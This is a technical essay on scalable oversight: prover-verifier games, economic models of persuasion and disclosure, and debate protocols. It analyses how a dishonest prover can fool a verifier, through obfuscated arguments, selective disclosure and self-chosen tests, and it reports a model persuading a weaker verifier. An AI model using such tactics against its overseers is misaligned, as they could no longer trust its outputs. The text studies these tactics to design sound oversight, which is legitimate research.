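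Hammond and Adam-Day describe one kind of problem where both conditions hold. First, similar questions must have similar error rates, so that a sample with an example near every question reveals the worst error. If 1,000 neighbourhoods cover all the questions, and the least likely has a probability of 1 in 10,000, about 99,000 examples reach all of them with 95% probability. Second, errors close to the worst must be common. If at least a tenth of questions always have an error within 0.05 of the worst, then a verifier with an average error of 0.001 cannot have a worst error above 0.06 (0.001/0.1 + 0.05).

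Code fits these assumptions poorly. In the paper's own dataset, half of the buggy programs are within seven single-character edits of a correct one. A verifier that responds almost identically to such a pair, accepting each with a probability of about 0.95, has an error of 0.05 on the correct program and 0.95 on the buggy one. The authors offer the proposition as a guide to when average-case training might be enough, and say that its conditions do not always hold.

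Even when both models are fixed, the average error on one set of questions can be a poor guide to the error on another. Zhang and colleagues report exchanges in which Claude Sonnet 4.6, without being told to deceive, defended answers to a smaller verifier, Claude Haiku 4.5. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, the verifier accepted 67% of initially correct answers unchanged and 15% of incorrect ones, for an average total error of 0.48. On 513 questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of correct answers and 32% of incorrect ones, for a total error of 1.07, which is no better than ignoring the prover and accepting answers at random.

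Conversations are a further source of unfamiliar inputs because the verifier's own replies affect what it sees next. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) analyses a verifier that checks a model's reasoning step by step and learns from transcripts in which a perfect verifier did the checking. If the learned verifier wrongly rejects a good step (a completeness error), the model may try something that never appeared in those transcripts, and the verifier may then accept a bad step (a soundness error). The paper proves that imitating a perfect verifier cannot in general balance the two errors well, but that training on transcripts produced by the learned verifier's own verdicts can.

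Another way to target the worst case is to add an adversary that chooses the questions. In Hammond and Adam-Day's version, the adversary picks one true claim and one false claim, and its reward is the verifier's total error on the two. Proposition 10 shows that the approximate equilibria of the original game match those of the new one if the verifier commits first, the prover second and the adversary last. Learning can then take fewer examples, because the adversary picks the claims that the verifier is most likely to get wrong. But the adversary must know which claims are true and be able to produce any possible question. For code, planting a bug in a correct program produces a claim known to be false, but this covers only the kinds of bug that someone thought to plant.

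The sneaky prover of Kirchner and colleagues does part of this. It looks for the most convincing wrong solution to each problem, but the problems themselves come from a fixed distribution. Their definition of soundness also covers only provers from the same model family as the helpful one. They argue that a verifier only needs to withstand the kind of model whose answers it will judge. Such a guarantee would have to be established again for a stronger model.

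When the structure of a task supplies a worst-case bound, as with random checks of a conference schedule, the bound doesn't have to be learned. Zhang and colleagues build their guarantees on bounds of this sort, but meeting them can require many checks. If a schedule has 100 requirements and a person carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, keeping false acceptances below 5% takes more than 300 passed checks. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a success rate averaged over people or tasks is not evidence for a bound that has to hold against every prover.

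### Several provers who cannot confer

Hammond and Adam-Day's mnip protocol adds a second prover with the same loss as the first. The two may agree on a plan beforehand, including shared random numbers, but cannot communicate once the questioning starts. The verifier can cross-examine them, for example by asking one to trace a program's whole run on some input and the other only for the value of one variable at one step. Provers that invent a trace risk contradicting each other, because neither knows what the other was asked.

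Theorem 11 extends the equivalence to this game. Soundness must now hold against every pair of provers, and the equilibrium must allow for the provers planning jointly. Because they share a loss, the proof can treat them as a single player whose two parts cannot communicate. In the classical theory, this separation lets the verifier handle problems whose certificates may be exponentially long. The theorem permits a shared strategy, so two copies of one model could serve as the provers, but they would need separate contexts so that neither could read the questions put to the other. In debate, by contrast, the provers have opposing incentives.

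### Finding a verifier-leading equilibrium

In their slides presenting the work at a 2025 conference, Hammond and Adam-Day say these equilibria are hard to reach because the losses depend on the worst case and the verifier has to lead. The second difficulty remains even when the worst question is known.

A toy game shows what leading requires. Let v be the weight that the verifier gives to certificates and p the rate at which the prover supplies them, both starting at 0. The prover's loss is ½(p − v)², so it supplies certificates as often as the verifier heeds them. The verifier's loss is (1 − p)², which does not contain v. The ordinary gradient with respect to v is therefore zero, and the verifier never starts to read. Its gradient as a leader is

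dL_v/dv = ∂L_v/∂v − (∂²L_p/∂v∂p) (∂²L_p/∂p²)⁻¹ (∂L_v/∂p),

where L_v and L_p are the two losses. The second term is the indirect effect through the prover's response. At the starting point the whole expression equals −2, so gradient descent raises v and the prover follows.

The exact update is impractical for a large network because it requires inverting a matrix that would have 10¹⁸ entries for a prover with a billion parameters. LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness") replaces the inverse with the prover's learning rate, so the verifier's update accounts for one training step by the prover instead of its full response. With a learning rate of 0.1, the gradient in the toy game is −0.2, which is smaller in magnitude than the exact gradient but has the correct sign.

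LOLA may fail to converge. An older method, LookAhead, also predicts the prover's next step but treats that step as fixed, so in the toy game its gradient stays at zero. Blending the two methods gives local convergence to stable points, though a stable point need not be a verifier-leading equilibrium.

Hammond and Adam-Day did not use the more advanced of these methods in their experiments. Kim and Lee use a simpler scheme that trains the players in turn and restarts each from its original weights in every round. They train the new verifier on messages from all earlier rounds, with each round counting twice as much as the one before, so the latest counts for more than half. This makes the verifier less likely to forget tricks from earlier rounds. But the verifier still learns from what provers have already done, whereas a leader would choose its rule by anticipating how provers will respond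 to it.

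## Economics: advice from someone with a stake in the decision

Economists have long studied the prover's situation under other names. In their models, an adviser knows something relevant and wants a particular decision. The decision-maker knows what the adviser wants and draws correct conclusions from what it hears. It may learn nothing or everything, depending mostly on whether it can check the adviser's messages and which player can commit to a strategy.

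### Messages that cost nothing

Economists call messages cheap talk if they are free to send and impossible to check. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such messages can convey when the players' interests partly agree. Suppose a program's quality is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The decision-maker wants to give the program a score equal to its quality, while the adviser wants the score to be higher by a fixed amount b. Each player's loss is the squared distance between the actual score and the score that player wants.

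If the decision-maker took the adviser's reports at face value, the adviser would add b to each one, so full honesty can't last. Crawford and Sobel prove that in equilibrium the adviser reveals only which of a few intervals the quality falls in. With b = 0.1, it can say "low" below 0.3 and "high" above, and the decision-maker responds with scores of 0.15 and 0.65. At a quality of exactly 0.3, the adviser wants a score of 0.4, which is halfway between those two scores, so it has no preference between them. It prefers 0.15 when the quality is lower and 0.65 when it is higher, so it never gains by lying.

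In this example each interval must be 4b wider than the one below it, according to a rule that Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, derives from the adviser's indifference at the boundaries. This limits how many intervals can fit:

| Adviser's bias, b | Most intervals possible | Decision-maker's root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.057 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.126 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.176 |
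| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 0.289 |

When the decision is yes or no, an adviser who always wants a "yes" conveys nothing. If one message got a "yes" more often than another, the adviser would send it whatever the truth was, so every message the adviser uses must be equally likely to get a "yes". A prover rewarded for acceptance whether or not its program is correct is in the same position whenever the verifier can't check its claims.

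Giving the decision-maker more options can make some honesty possible. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller earns the same from either, so it has no reason to lie about which is better, and its recommendation raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. But this honesty may be fragile, because a seller that privately earned slightly more from one good would recommend that one regardless of quality.

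### Evidence the adviser can withhold but not forge

The outcome is very different if the adviser can stay silent or be vague but can't lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a monopolist selling boxes that hold up to 100 apples. Buyers can't see inside before they pay, but they can count the apples afterwards. It may seem that a seller with a poor box should say nothing and let buyers assume an average one. The reason this fails is known as unravelling:

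1. A seller with 100 apples says so, because any vaguer statement would bring a lower price.
2. Buyers then know that a box without that claim holds at most 99 apples, so a seller with 99 gains by disclosing the number.
3. The same reasoning applies to 98, then 97, and so on down to one apple.
4. Only a seller with an empty box has nothing to gain from disclosure, so buyers take silence to mean that the box is empty.

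Vague statements fail for the same reason. A buyer who hears that a box holds at least six apples concludes that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven".

The argument holds only if the seller knows the contents and buyers know that the seller knows. Disclosure and checking must also take no money or effort. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who would have to teach a patient four years of medicine to explain a contribution to ulcer research. The doctor could more easily claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, but that claim is too vague for anyone to check.

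In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a more general version, in which a salesman has N pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each one. In one Nash equilibrium, the buyer ignores every report and the salesman says nothing useful, much like the bad equilibria of the simultaneous prover-verifier game. Milgrom rules this out by requiring the buyer to respond sensibly to any report, even an unexpected one. The salesman then discloses everything relevant, because the buyer assumes the worst about anything missing.

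This scepticism works only if the buyer can tell that something is missing. Suppose half of all programs are correct, and the prover can find a certificate for 80% of the correct ones. A prover with a buggy program can pass for one with a correct program who failed to find a certificate. Among programs without a certificate, one in six is correct (0.1/0.6). The verifier's best response is still to reject them all, but it then rejects a fifth of the correct programs.

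Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k of the N facts. In equilibrium, the salesman shows the k most favourable ones. If a verifier has time to read only five of a program's hundred test results, and the prover chooses which five, a program that passes five tests looks the same as one that passes ninety-nine. Every result shown is true, and the verifier knows how the prover selected them, but five results are too few to distinguish the two programs.

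### Choosing the investigation in advance

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the adviser decides beforehand what evidence will exist, but cannot lie about it or hide it. Their main example has a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a court that wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The court considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so it convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%.

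The prosecutor chooses an investigation, which the court knows about, and must report the result. The prosecutor's best choice incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Of every 100 defendants, it incriminates 60, of whom 30 are guilty. An incriminated defendant is therefore guilty with a probability of exactly 50%, so the court convicts all 60.

| Investigation | Convictions per 100 | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
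|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Reveals everything | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Best for the prosecutor | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The court reasons perfectly, yet it makes as many errors as it would with no investigation. A prover that chooses its own tests could achieve the same result while reporting every outcome honestly. If 30% of programs are correct, it could pick a test suite that every correct program passes, along with three in seven of the buggy ones.

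The prosecutor's commitment makes this possible. If the prosecutor could see the result and then report whatever it liked, it would always report an incriminating one, so the report would leave the probability of guilt at 30% and the court would acquit everyone. By binding itself to report clearly innocent defendants as such, the prosecutor makes its incriminating results credible. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome is the same if the prosecutor may withhold a result but not falsify it, because the court then takes silence as a sign that the result was unfavorable to the prosecutor. They also prove that an adviser who can commit does at least as well as in any other communication game with the same preferences and prior beliefs. The 60% conviction rate is therefore the highest any prosecutor could achieve with this court.

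The court can lower this limit by demanding stronger evidence. If it convicted only when guilt was at least 90% likely, the prosecutor could win convictions in at most a third of cases (0.3/0.9), and nine in ten of those convicted would be guilty. The prosecutor also has to know the threshold. If the prosecutor aimed to show that guilt was 50% likely but the court required 60%, there would be no convictions. Robertson studied trial judges who are especially averse to convicting the innocent, and finds that the prosecutor still benefits from persuasion, but only if the prosecutor does not underestimate that aversion.

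A decision-maker who is easier to persuade may learn less. If the court convicted at a 30% probability of guilt, it would convict everyone by default, and the prosecutor would have no reason to investigate. Closer agreement between the two can therefore reduce communication in this model, whereas it helps communication in Crawford and Sobel's.

A high acceptance rate is also weak evidence of how many claims are true. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) describes an inexperienced prosecutor who knows only that a court convicts 40% of defendants. If earlier prosecutors persuaded the court optimally, half of those convicted were guilty and none of those acquitted were, so only 20% of defendants were guilty. But close to 70% of defendants could be guilty if everyone convicted was guilty and everyone acquitted had just under a 50% chance of being guilty.

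The prosecutor's strategy depends on a payoff that jumps at a threshold. On a graph of the adviser's payoff against the decision-maker's belief, an investigation that leads to one of two beliefs gives an average payoff on the straight line between the corresponding points. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 for beliefs below 50% and 1 for beliefs of 50% or more. At the starting belief of 30%, the line from a belief of 0% to a belief of 50% has a height of 0.6. The payoff without an investigation is 0, so the investigation raises the prosecutor's average payoff by 0.6.

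With the concave log-loss payoff from the earlier prover-first game, every such line lies below the graph, so the prosecutor would stay silent. Silence would give the prosecutor a loss of 1.20. An investigation that moved the court's probability of guilt to either 50% or 5% would give an average loss of 1.72. The investigation that wins the most convictions would give an infinite average loss, because it sometimes proves the defendant innocent.

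### A decision-maker with time for one check

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) instead lets the decision-maker commit to a rule for responding to claims. In one example, an employer wants to hire candidates who did well in both previous jobs, but has time to interview only one former employer. The candidate can say anything, and the employer announces in advance how it will respond to each claim.

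No rule can eliminate mistakes. Glazer and Rubinstein consider three candidates, one who did well in both jobs, one who did well only in the first, and one who did well only in the second. They prove that the probabilities of a mistake for these three add up to at least 1. Whatever the candidate who did well in both says, the employer either rejects that person, which is a mistake, or accepts after checking at most one job. If the employer accepts, someone who did well only in that job could say the same thing and get hired, which is also a mistake.

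Random checks can still reduce mistakes. Suppose a candidate has had three jobs, each equally likely to have gone well or badly, and deserves the position if at least two went well. If the employer asks for the names of two good jobs and checks one at random, it makes a mistake in 3/16 of cases, compared with 1/4 under the best rule without randomness. With two jobs and any mix of candidates, the employer can keep mistakes to at most 1/3 of cases by either rejecting everyone or checking a random job.

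The candidate's words matter here, although they would convey nothing without a check. In another example, performance in each of two jobs is a number from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and the employer wants to hire the candidate only if the two numbers add up to at least 1. An employer who ignores the candidate and checks one job is wrong 1/4 of the time. If the candidate instead chooses which job is checked and must show a value of at least 2/3, the employer is wrong only 1/6 of the time, because the candidate directs the check to the more useful job.

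These results assume that each check is accurate and that the employer knows how common each kind of candidate is. Glazer and Rubinstein show that the employer need not be able to commit to its rule, because the candidate has an optimal strategy that gives the employer good reason to follow it anyway. This parallels the theorem by Anil and colleagues that every verifier-leading equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. In both cases, reaching the good equilibrium remains difficult.

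### Competition between interested parties

Another remedy is to hear from several advisers. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies when competition between advisers can replace the decision-maker's scepticism. A naive decision-maker believes the facts it sees and infers nothing from silence, so a lone adviser would show it only the facts that favour the adviser's preferred decision. If a second adviser knows the same facts, can prove them at no cost and wants the opposite decision, every fact that matters favours one of the two, and that adviser has a reason to disclose it.

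This argument requires the two sides to have opposed interests, because two salesmen for the same product would both hide the same defect. It also requires shared knowledge, since an opponent can't reveal a fact that only the other side knows.

*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* shows that if disclosure is costly, each adviser may disclose less when others disclose more, which can leave the decision-maker worse off with an additional adviser. If concealment or falsification is costly instead, disclosure by one adviser encourages disclosure by the others.

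Competition between advisers can encourage honesty even in cheap talk. Wolitzky describes a rule under which the decision-maker believes two advisers if their reports agree, and otherwise takes an action that both dislike. Neither adviser can then gain by being the only one to lie. The rule can't be applied when one adviser wants "yes" and the other "no", because there is no decision that both dislike. Two advisers who want the same outcome could also gain by agreeing on a lie.

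### Paying for truth

In the models so far, the adviser's goals are fixed. In *Rational Proofs*, Azar and Micali (2012) let the verifier pay the prover and choose payments that make honesty the most profitable strategy. They use a scoring rule, a formula that sets a forecaster's payment based on the forecast and the outcome, so that an honest forecast earns the most on average.

For example, suppose a verifier wants to know on what fraction of a million inputs a program works. The prover reports a fraction p. The verifier runs the program on one random input, sets x to 1 if the output is correct and 0 if not, and pays 1 − (x − p)². If the true fraction is t, the average payment is

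1 − t(1 − t) − (p − t)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when p = t. The verifier gets an exact answer from a single test, whereas estimating the fraction to within one percentage point by testing alone would take thousands of tests.

The weakness is that some lies barely reduce the prover's payment. If the program fails on one input in a million, a prover that calls it perfect loses 10⁻¹² on average. Chen, McCauley and Singh measure this loss with the utility gap in *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs*. A protocol for cooperating provers has a utility gap of u if a wrong answer lowers their total expected payment by 1/u. The protocol may fail if the provers don't care about a loss that small, and it fails if they gain more than 1/u in some other way from having the wrong answer accepted. An ordinary interactive proof doesn't have this weakness, because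 its soundness doesn't depend on what the prover wants.

Chen, McCauley and Singh extend the idea to several provers who each care only about their own payment. In their example, a client hires Merlin to solve a problem and Megan to check the answer, and sets the payments so that Megan gains by agreeing with a correct answer and by contradicting a wrong one. Provers who share a payment might give a wrong answer early to earn more from later questions. In a zero-sum contest, one prover has to win, so the client must assume that the winner is honest. Separate payments avoid both weaknesses, and the paper proves that a client who uses them can solve harder problems than one who uses a zero-sum contest. The provers in these theorems have unlimited computing power and can't see one another's messages.

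### When the verifier has no reason to check

A verifier that works for pay may also have poor incentives. Suppose each check costs it $1 and it earns $50 for every cheat it catches. Checking is profitable only if more than 2% of claims are false. If provers become more honest than that, the verifier earns more by approving everything without checking, which makes cheating profitable again. Because of this problem, called the verifier's dilemma, a system can't rely on bounties alone to keep cheating near zero.

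*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem for a blockchain system that pays provers to train machine-learning models. Its solution, capture-the-flag, places harmless deviations in the work and rewards verifiers for finding them. With the numbers above, deviations in a tenth of all claims would earn verifiers an average of 5 per check, well above the cost of 1, even if no prover cheated.

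To keep provers honest, Zhao and colleagues have the verifier repeat randomly chosen stages of the training. They aim to make the expected penalty for cheating larger than the value of the computation it saves, which doesn't require catching every cheat. An earlier protocol checked the largest updates to the model because these seemed the most suspicious, but researchers found ways to craft fakes that passed. A prover can't prepare for a random check in this way. But the guarantee covers only provers that cheat to save computation, and one that wanted to sabotage the model might accept the penalty.

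### Which assumptions hold for trained models

The assumption that the adviser can't lie carries over only to messages the verifier can check mechanically, such as a certificate or a test it reruns. A prover's statement that it looked for bugs and found none is cheap talk. Unravelling therefore applies to a prover that must supply certificates and can usually find them, but not to one that describes its work in prose.

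The economic models also assume that the decision-maker interprets messages correctly, including silence. A verifier that keeps training on true labels comes close to this for the kinds of question it sees. If a missing certificate usually means a bug, the verifier reduces its loss by learning to treat a missing certificate as a bad sign. A fixed judge isn't corrected in this way, so if it assumes that silent provers have nothing to hide, they have no reason to disclose anything and the unravelling doesn't begin.

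The assumption of commitment applies less directly to provers. A deployed prover has fixed weights, so it follows a fixed strategy, much like the prosecutor. But during training, the prover usually adapts to the current verifier instead of leading. Bayesian persuasion describes a prover trained as a leader. For other provers, it gives only an upper limit on what they could gain from a rational verifier.

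Payments carry over easily to training because a developer can use a scoring rule as the reward. But gradient descent works from noisy samples, so a penalty of 10⁻¹² would have no visible effect. A rational proof is therefore useful in training only if every wrong answer carries a large penalty. Once training ends, the rewards stop and honesty depends on what the prover has learned. The theorems don't guarantee that a network will keep acting as if it were still being rewarded.

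The verifier's dilemma has a counterpart in training. If only 1% of training programs have bugs, a verifier that always gives a 99% probability of correctness has an average log loss of 0.056 without reading any code, so learning to find bugs can reduce its loss by no more than 0.056. If half the programs have bugs, a verifier that reads nothing has a loss of at least 0.693, and learning to find bugs can reduce its loss by about twelve times as much. Planting bugs in correct programs, as Hammond and Adam-Day did to create their dataset, therefore serves the same purpose as the flags.

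## Theory: two provers arguing against each other

Another way to find the errors in a prover's argument is to reward a second prover for attacking it. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two models argue for opposing answers before a human judge, who picks the winner. If the winner scores +1 and the loser −1, the true label has no direct effect on either reward. But if one model lies, the other can improve its chance of winning by exposing the lie.

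Suppose Alice argues that a program meets its specification and Bob argues that it doesn't. If the program has a bug, Bob can name an input that triggers it, and the judge runs the program on that input. If there is no bug, the program works correctly on any input Bob names, and he loses. The judge needs only one test to reach the right verdict. As with competing advisers in economics, however, this works only if Bob knows about the bug.

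### Checking a million steps by checking one

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that, if both debaters play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who reads a single written argument can decide only questions in NP.

A long computation shows how the extra power arises. Suppose a program runs for 2²⁰ (about a million) steps, and its memory is small enough to write down. Alice says it ends by printing "yes", and Bob disagrees.

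1. Alice states what the memory contains halfway through the run.
2. Bob picks the half he disputes. He says either that the first half doesn't lead to Alice's midpoint, or that the second half doesn't lead from there to "yes".
3. They repeat these moves on the disputed half. After 20 rounds a single step remains, and the judge checks it.

If Alice's answer is false, at least one half must contain an error whatever midpoint she states, so Bob can always choose a half with an error until the game reaches a single faulty step. If her answer is true, she can state the real midpoints, and Bob has no error to find. The honest side wins in both cases. A program with polynomial memory can run for an exponential number of steps, but repeated halving reduces them to one in a polynomial number of rounds. This form of debate can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory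 could work through every possible debate one at a time.

Barnes and Christiano (2020) later added cross-examination, in which a debater questions separate copies of its opponent that cannot see each other's answers. This commits the opponent to a consistent story, so debate can handle the same exponentially long certificates as the separated provers in Hammond and Adam-Day's mnip protocol.

A single prover can also handle every problem in PSPACE, but the classical method turns the claim into equations over a finite number system. This fails when the computation consults a person, because the verifier would need the person's answers at points in the number system that don't correspond to any real question. Debate leaves the questions put to the person unchanged, and Chen and colleagues describe it as a way around this obstacle.

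### The premise about lying

The PSPACE theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. In the halving game, Bob needs to know what the memory really contains at the midpoint, which may mean running half a million steps himself. If only one half contains an error each time and he has to guess which, his chance of reaching the faulty step is about one in a million.

The game's structure therefore guarantees that a false answer has a false part, but not that Bob can find it. For models with limited computing power, Irving, Christiano and Amodei also assume that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which could be true for some subjects but not others.

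The premise also depends on how well matched the debaters are. Geoffrey Irving, now chief scientist of the alignment research organisation Resolution, gave an analogy from Go in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. A model trained only to beat an opponent of fixed strength learns moves that exploit that opponent's weaknesses, and then loses badly to a strong player. A debater trained against a weak critic could likewise learn arguments that succeed only because the critic misses their flaws.

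### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano found a case where the premise fails. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the problem came from experiments Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which people debated the answers to physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to block them, but then she found one she could not block. The dishonest debater made a long, plausible argument with many parts, and neither debater could say which part was wrong. The honest debater could only insist that there was a flaw somewhere, and the dishonest one could reply that if the flaw were real, it would be possible to point it out.

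*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates the obfuscated arguments problem with prime numbers. Suppose N is the product of two secret primes of 300 digits each, and Alice claims that N is prime. Both debaters can quickly test that she is wrong, but no publicly known method could find the factors in a reasonable time. Alice divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of N into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten subclaims is false, and Bob has roughly a one in ten chance of picking it to dispute. Alice then divides the disputed range into ten again, so Bob has to guess correctly in every round.

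The judge can't fix this by distrusting such arguments. If N were prime, an honest Alice could present the same ten ranges, and a dishonest Bob could say that one of them contained a factor he couldn't locate. The two debates would look alike, so a judge who accepts any argument that survives attack will be wrong when N is composite, and one who rejects arguments on vague suspicion will be wrong when N is prime.

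In this example, Bob could get around the problem by showing the working of the fast test, if the rules let him make his own argument. A model that recognises a false claim through trained intuition may have no working to show. Irving describes the general danger as a model being better at producing evidence for a claim than evidence against it, when the evidence against should decide the matter. He expects this to affect every method of scalable oversight (using AI assistance to supervise work that people can't judge alone) and says there is no good solution yet.

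Experiments that find no obfuscation are weak evidence that it is rare. In an online comment, Irving argues that most experiments on scalable oversight since the original work have been too underpowered to detect it. He also told 80,000 Hours that current models lose accuracy after a few turns of adversarial reasoning, whereas the halving game needs 20 rounds for a million steps.

### Doubly-efficient debate

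One reply is to restrict debate to procedures that an honest debater can feasibly carry out in full. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. The debate is doubly efficient because the judge also does far less work than either debater.

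Suppose a lawyer could assess any clause of a 1,000-clause contract, but having the lawyer read all of them would be too expensive for a single training label. Alice writes out the whole review, including the verdict she predicts the lawyer would give on each clause and how these verdicts combine into a conclusion. Bob does the same review and points to the first place where his differs from hers. The judge checks only that place, which takes at most one question to the lawyer.

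Alice can't hide a flaw, because Bob knows what every line of the review should contain. In the prime number example, the equivalent would be the fast test, whose steps Bob can repeat, and Alice couldn't introduce her ten ranges.

Human answers vary, so the protocols also cover procedures with random answers. Alice states the probability that a person would approve a clause, and the judge estimates it by asking repeatedly. If a small shift in the answer probabilities can move the probability of the conclusion by up to K times as much, the judge needs about K² answers, because making an estimate K times more precise takes K² times as many samples. The researchers formalised one of their theorems in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs.

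This reply works only if someone can write down a procedure that breaks the question into human judgements, and if the honest debater can run it and predict each judgement. Meeting both conditions is plausible for a contract review, but less so for a scientific hunch, where a model might be right without being able to reconstruct the judgements that would lead a person to the same view.

### Prover-estimator debate

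In 2025, the same three researchers addressed obfuscation by changing Bob's task. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, he only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than find the flaw.

1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into q subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
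4. The game continues with that subclaim until it reaches a question that the judge can answer.

A simplified payoff shows why hiding a flaw stops being profitable. Let z be 1 if the chosen subclaim is true and 0 if it is false, and let p be the probability Bob gives that it is true. Alice earns z − p if she says "too low" and p − z if she says "too high", and Bob loses whatever she gains. Suppose her argument has 100 subclaims, one of them is false, and neither player knows which.

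| Bob's probability for every subclaim | Alice's average from "too high" | Alice's average from "too low" |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | −0.09 | +0.09 |

Bob answers 0.99 for every subclaim, which leaves Alice no profitable bet even though he doesn't know where the flaw is. His estimates also count against her main claim. If the claim needs all 100 subclaims, and each holds independently with a probability of 0.99, the chance that they all hold is only 37%. In the older game Alice benefited because Bob didn't know where the flaw was, but here she can't beat his estimates because she doesn't know either. If she did know which subclaim was false, she could earn 0.99 by saying "too high", but she would expose the flaw in her own argument.

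The published protocol gives rewards in every round. If Alice hides the flaw again one level down, Bob's probability is off by at most 1/q² with q subclaims, or one in 10,000 with 100, so repeated obfuscation leaves her less and less to exploit. The general result uses computational indistinguishability, meaning that no player with limited computing power can tell two things apart. Bob's estimates can be untrue as long as Alice can't find a systematic error in them, and he can achieve this with computing power comparable to hers.

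The protocol can put honest provers at a disadvantage. Suppose all 100 subclaims are true, but Bob again says 0.99 for each. Alice can earn only 0.01 by disputing one of his estimates, and proving that a subclaim is certain instead of 99% likely may be difficult. If his estimates stand, they give her true conclusion only a 37% chance. The paper therefore assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims make little difference to the probability of the conclusion. Alice's argument isn't stable, because it needs all 100 subclaims. It would be stable if it rested on 100 independent pieces of evidence and any 51 were enough, because the conclusion would remain almost certain if each piece held with a probability of 0.99.

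The theorem requires stability, so it does not apply to many ordinary chains of reasoning unless someone can restate them with more redundancy, in a form Alice can use. Irving stresses that it also requires A-provability, which means that Alice knows how to answer the claims correctly. Without this requirement, one could make almost any problem look stable by encoding it in a finite number system, where many independent pieces of evidence point to the same conclusion, but Alice might be unable to supply that evidence.

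### A helper and a saboteur

Merlin-Arthur classifiers also use two provers but give them different, fixed jobs. Wäldchen and colleagues (2024) developed them to make image classifiers interpretable. Arthur, the classifier, sees only a small part of an image. Merlin chooses a part to help Arthur name the right class, while Morgana chooses a part to make him name a wrong one. Arthur may also answer "don't know", which protects him from Morgana but counts as a failure for Merlin.

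Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could agree on a code. Suppose every picture of a boat or an island contains both sea and sky. Merlin could show a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would then be right every time, although neither patch is evidence of the class. Anil and colleagues warn about this kind of "tell". Morgana breaks the code by showing Arthur the sky from a picture of a boat.

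Low error rates against both provers therefore imply that the chosen features are informative, but how informative also depends on the asymmetric feature correlation, κ, which measures how unevenly features cluster in the images of the two classes. In the simplest case, with equally common classes, equally able provers and no completeness error, an average feature points to the right class with a probability of at least 1/(1 + κε_s), where ε_s is the soundness error.

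Suppose each of 100 boat pictures contains a different patch, and one of 100 island pictures contains all 100 patches. Each patch appears in one boat picture and one island picture, so it is no better than a coin toss as evidence of a boat. But Morgana can use these patches to fool Arthur on only one island picture in 100, so the soundness error is 1%. Here κ is 100, which lowers the guarantee to 50%. If κ were 1, the guarantee would be 99% with the same soundness error.

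The helpful and sneaky provers of Kirchner and colleagues divide the roles in a similar way. In both pairs, one prover's reward already favours correct answers, so neither setup relies on competition to make a prover honest. But computing that reward during training requires true labels, which debate is meant to do without. The guarantee also depends on how well Morgana finds features that would fool Arthur. If she misses half of them, the measured soundness error is too low and the guarantee is overstated.

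### Returning to one prover

Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes that the two models have equal abilities and that one is truthful. The second objection is only partly right, because debate doesn't require either model to be honest by disposition. In its theorems, an honest strategy wins, so a model trained to win has an incentive to use it. But this incentive matters only if training finds the honest strategy, and if both debaters lie, the judge may have no true answer to choose.

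In their alternative, a lone prover writes down questions and answers, and the verifier checks some of them at random. The verifier also needs to know that these are the right questions, which is difficult when later questions depend on earlier answers. A dishonest prover could keep changing its earlier answers to suit whatever the verifier asked next. To prevent this, the prover starts by sending a checksum for each batch of questions and answers, which is a short value calculated from the whole batch. The prover must later show that its entries match the checksum.

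If the questions come in d successive batches, and the result can tolerate errors in a fraction ε of the answers, the verifier needs roughly d/ε answers from the person to guard against a prover with unlimited computing power. With five batches and a tolerance of 1%, that is about 500 answers, ignoring smaller factors. The version that needs about 1/ε answers, or 100 in this example, is secure only against cheating provers limited to polynomial time. Another protocol needs only one query, but the source of the answers must follow a low-degree polynomial. A database can be encoded this way, but there is no reason to expect human judgement to follow such a polynomial.

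Robustness resembles stability, since both exclude conclusions that depend on a single detail. Stability limits the effect of slight doubts about many subclaims at once, while robustness limits the effect of a few completely wrong answers. Trial division of a large number meets neither condition, because a single factor reverses the result.

The protocols place different demands on the provers:

| Protocol | Ability | Honesty |
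|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Both debaters can find optimal moves | Honest play wins, so competition should encourage it |
| Doubly-efficient debate | The honest debater can run the whole procedure, and the liar may have unlimited computing power | Honest play wins |
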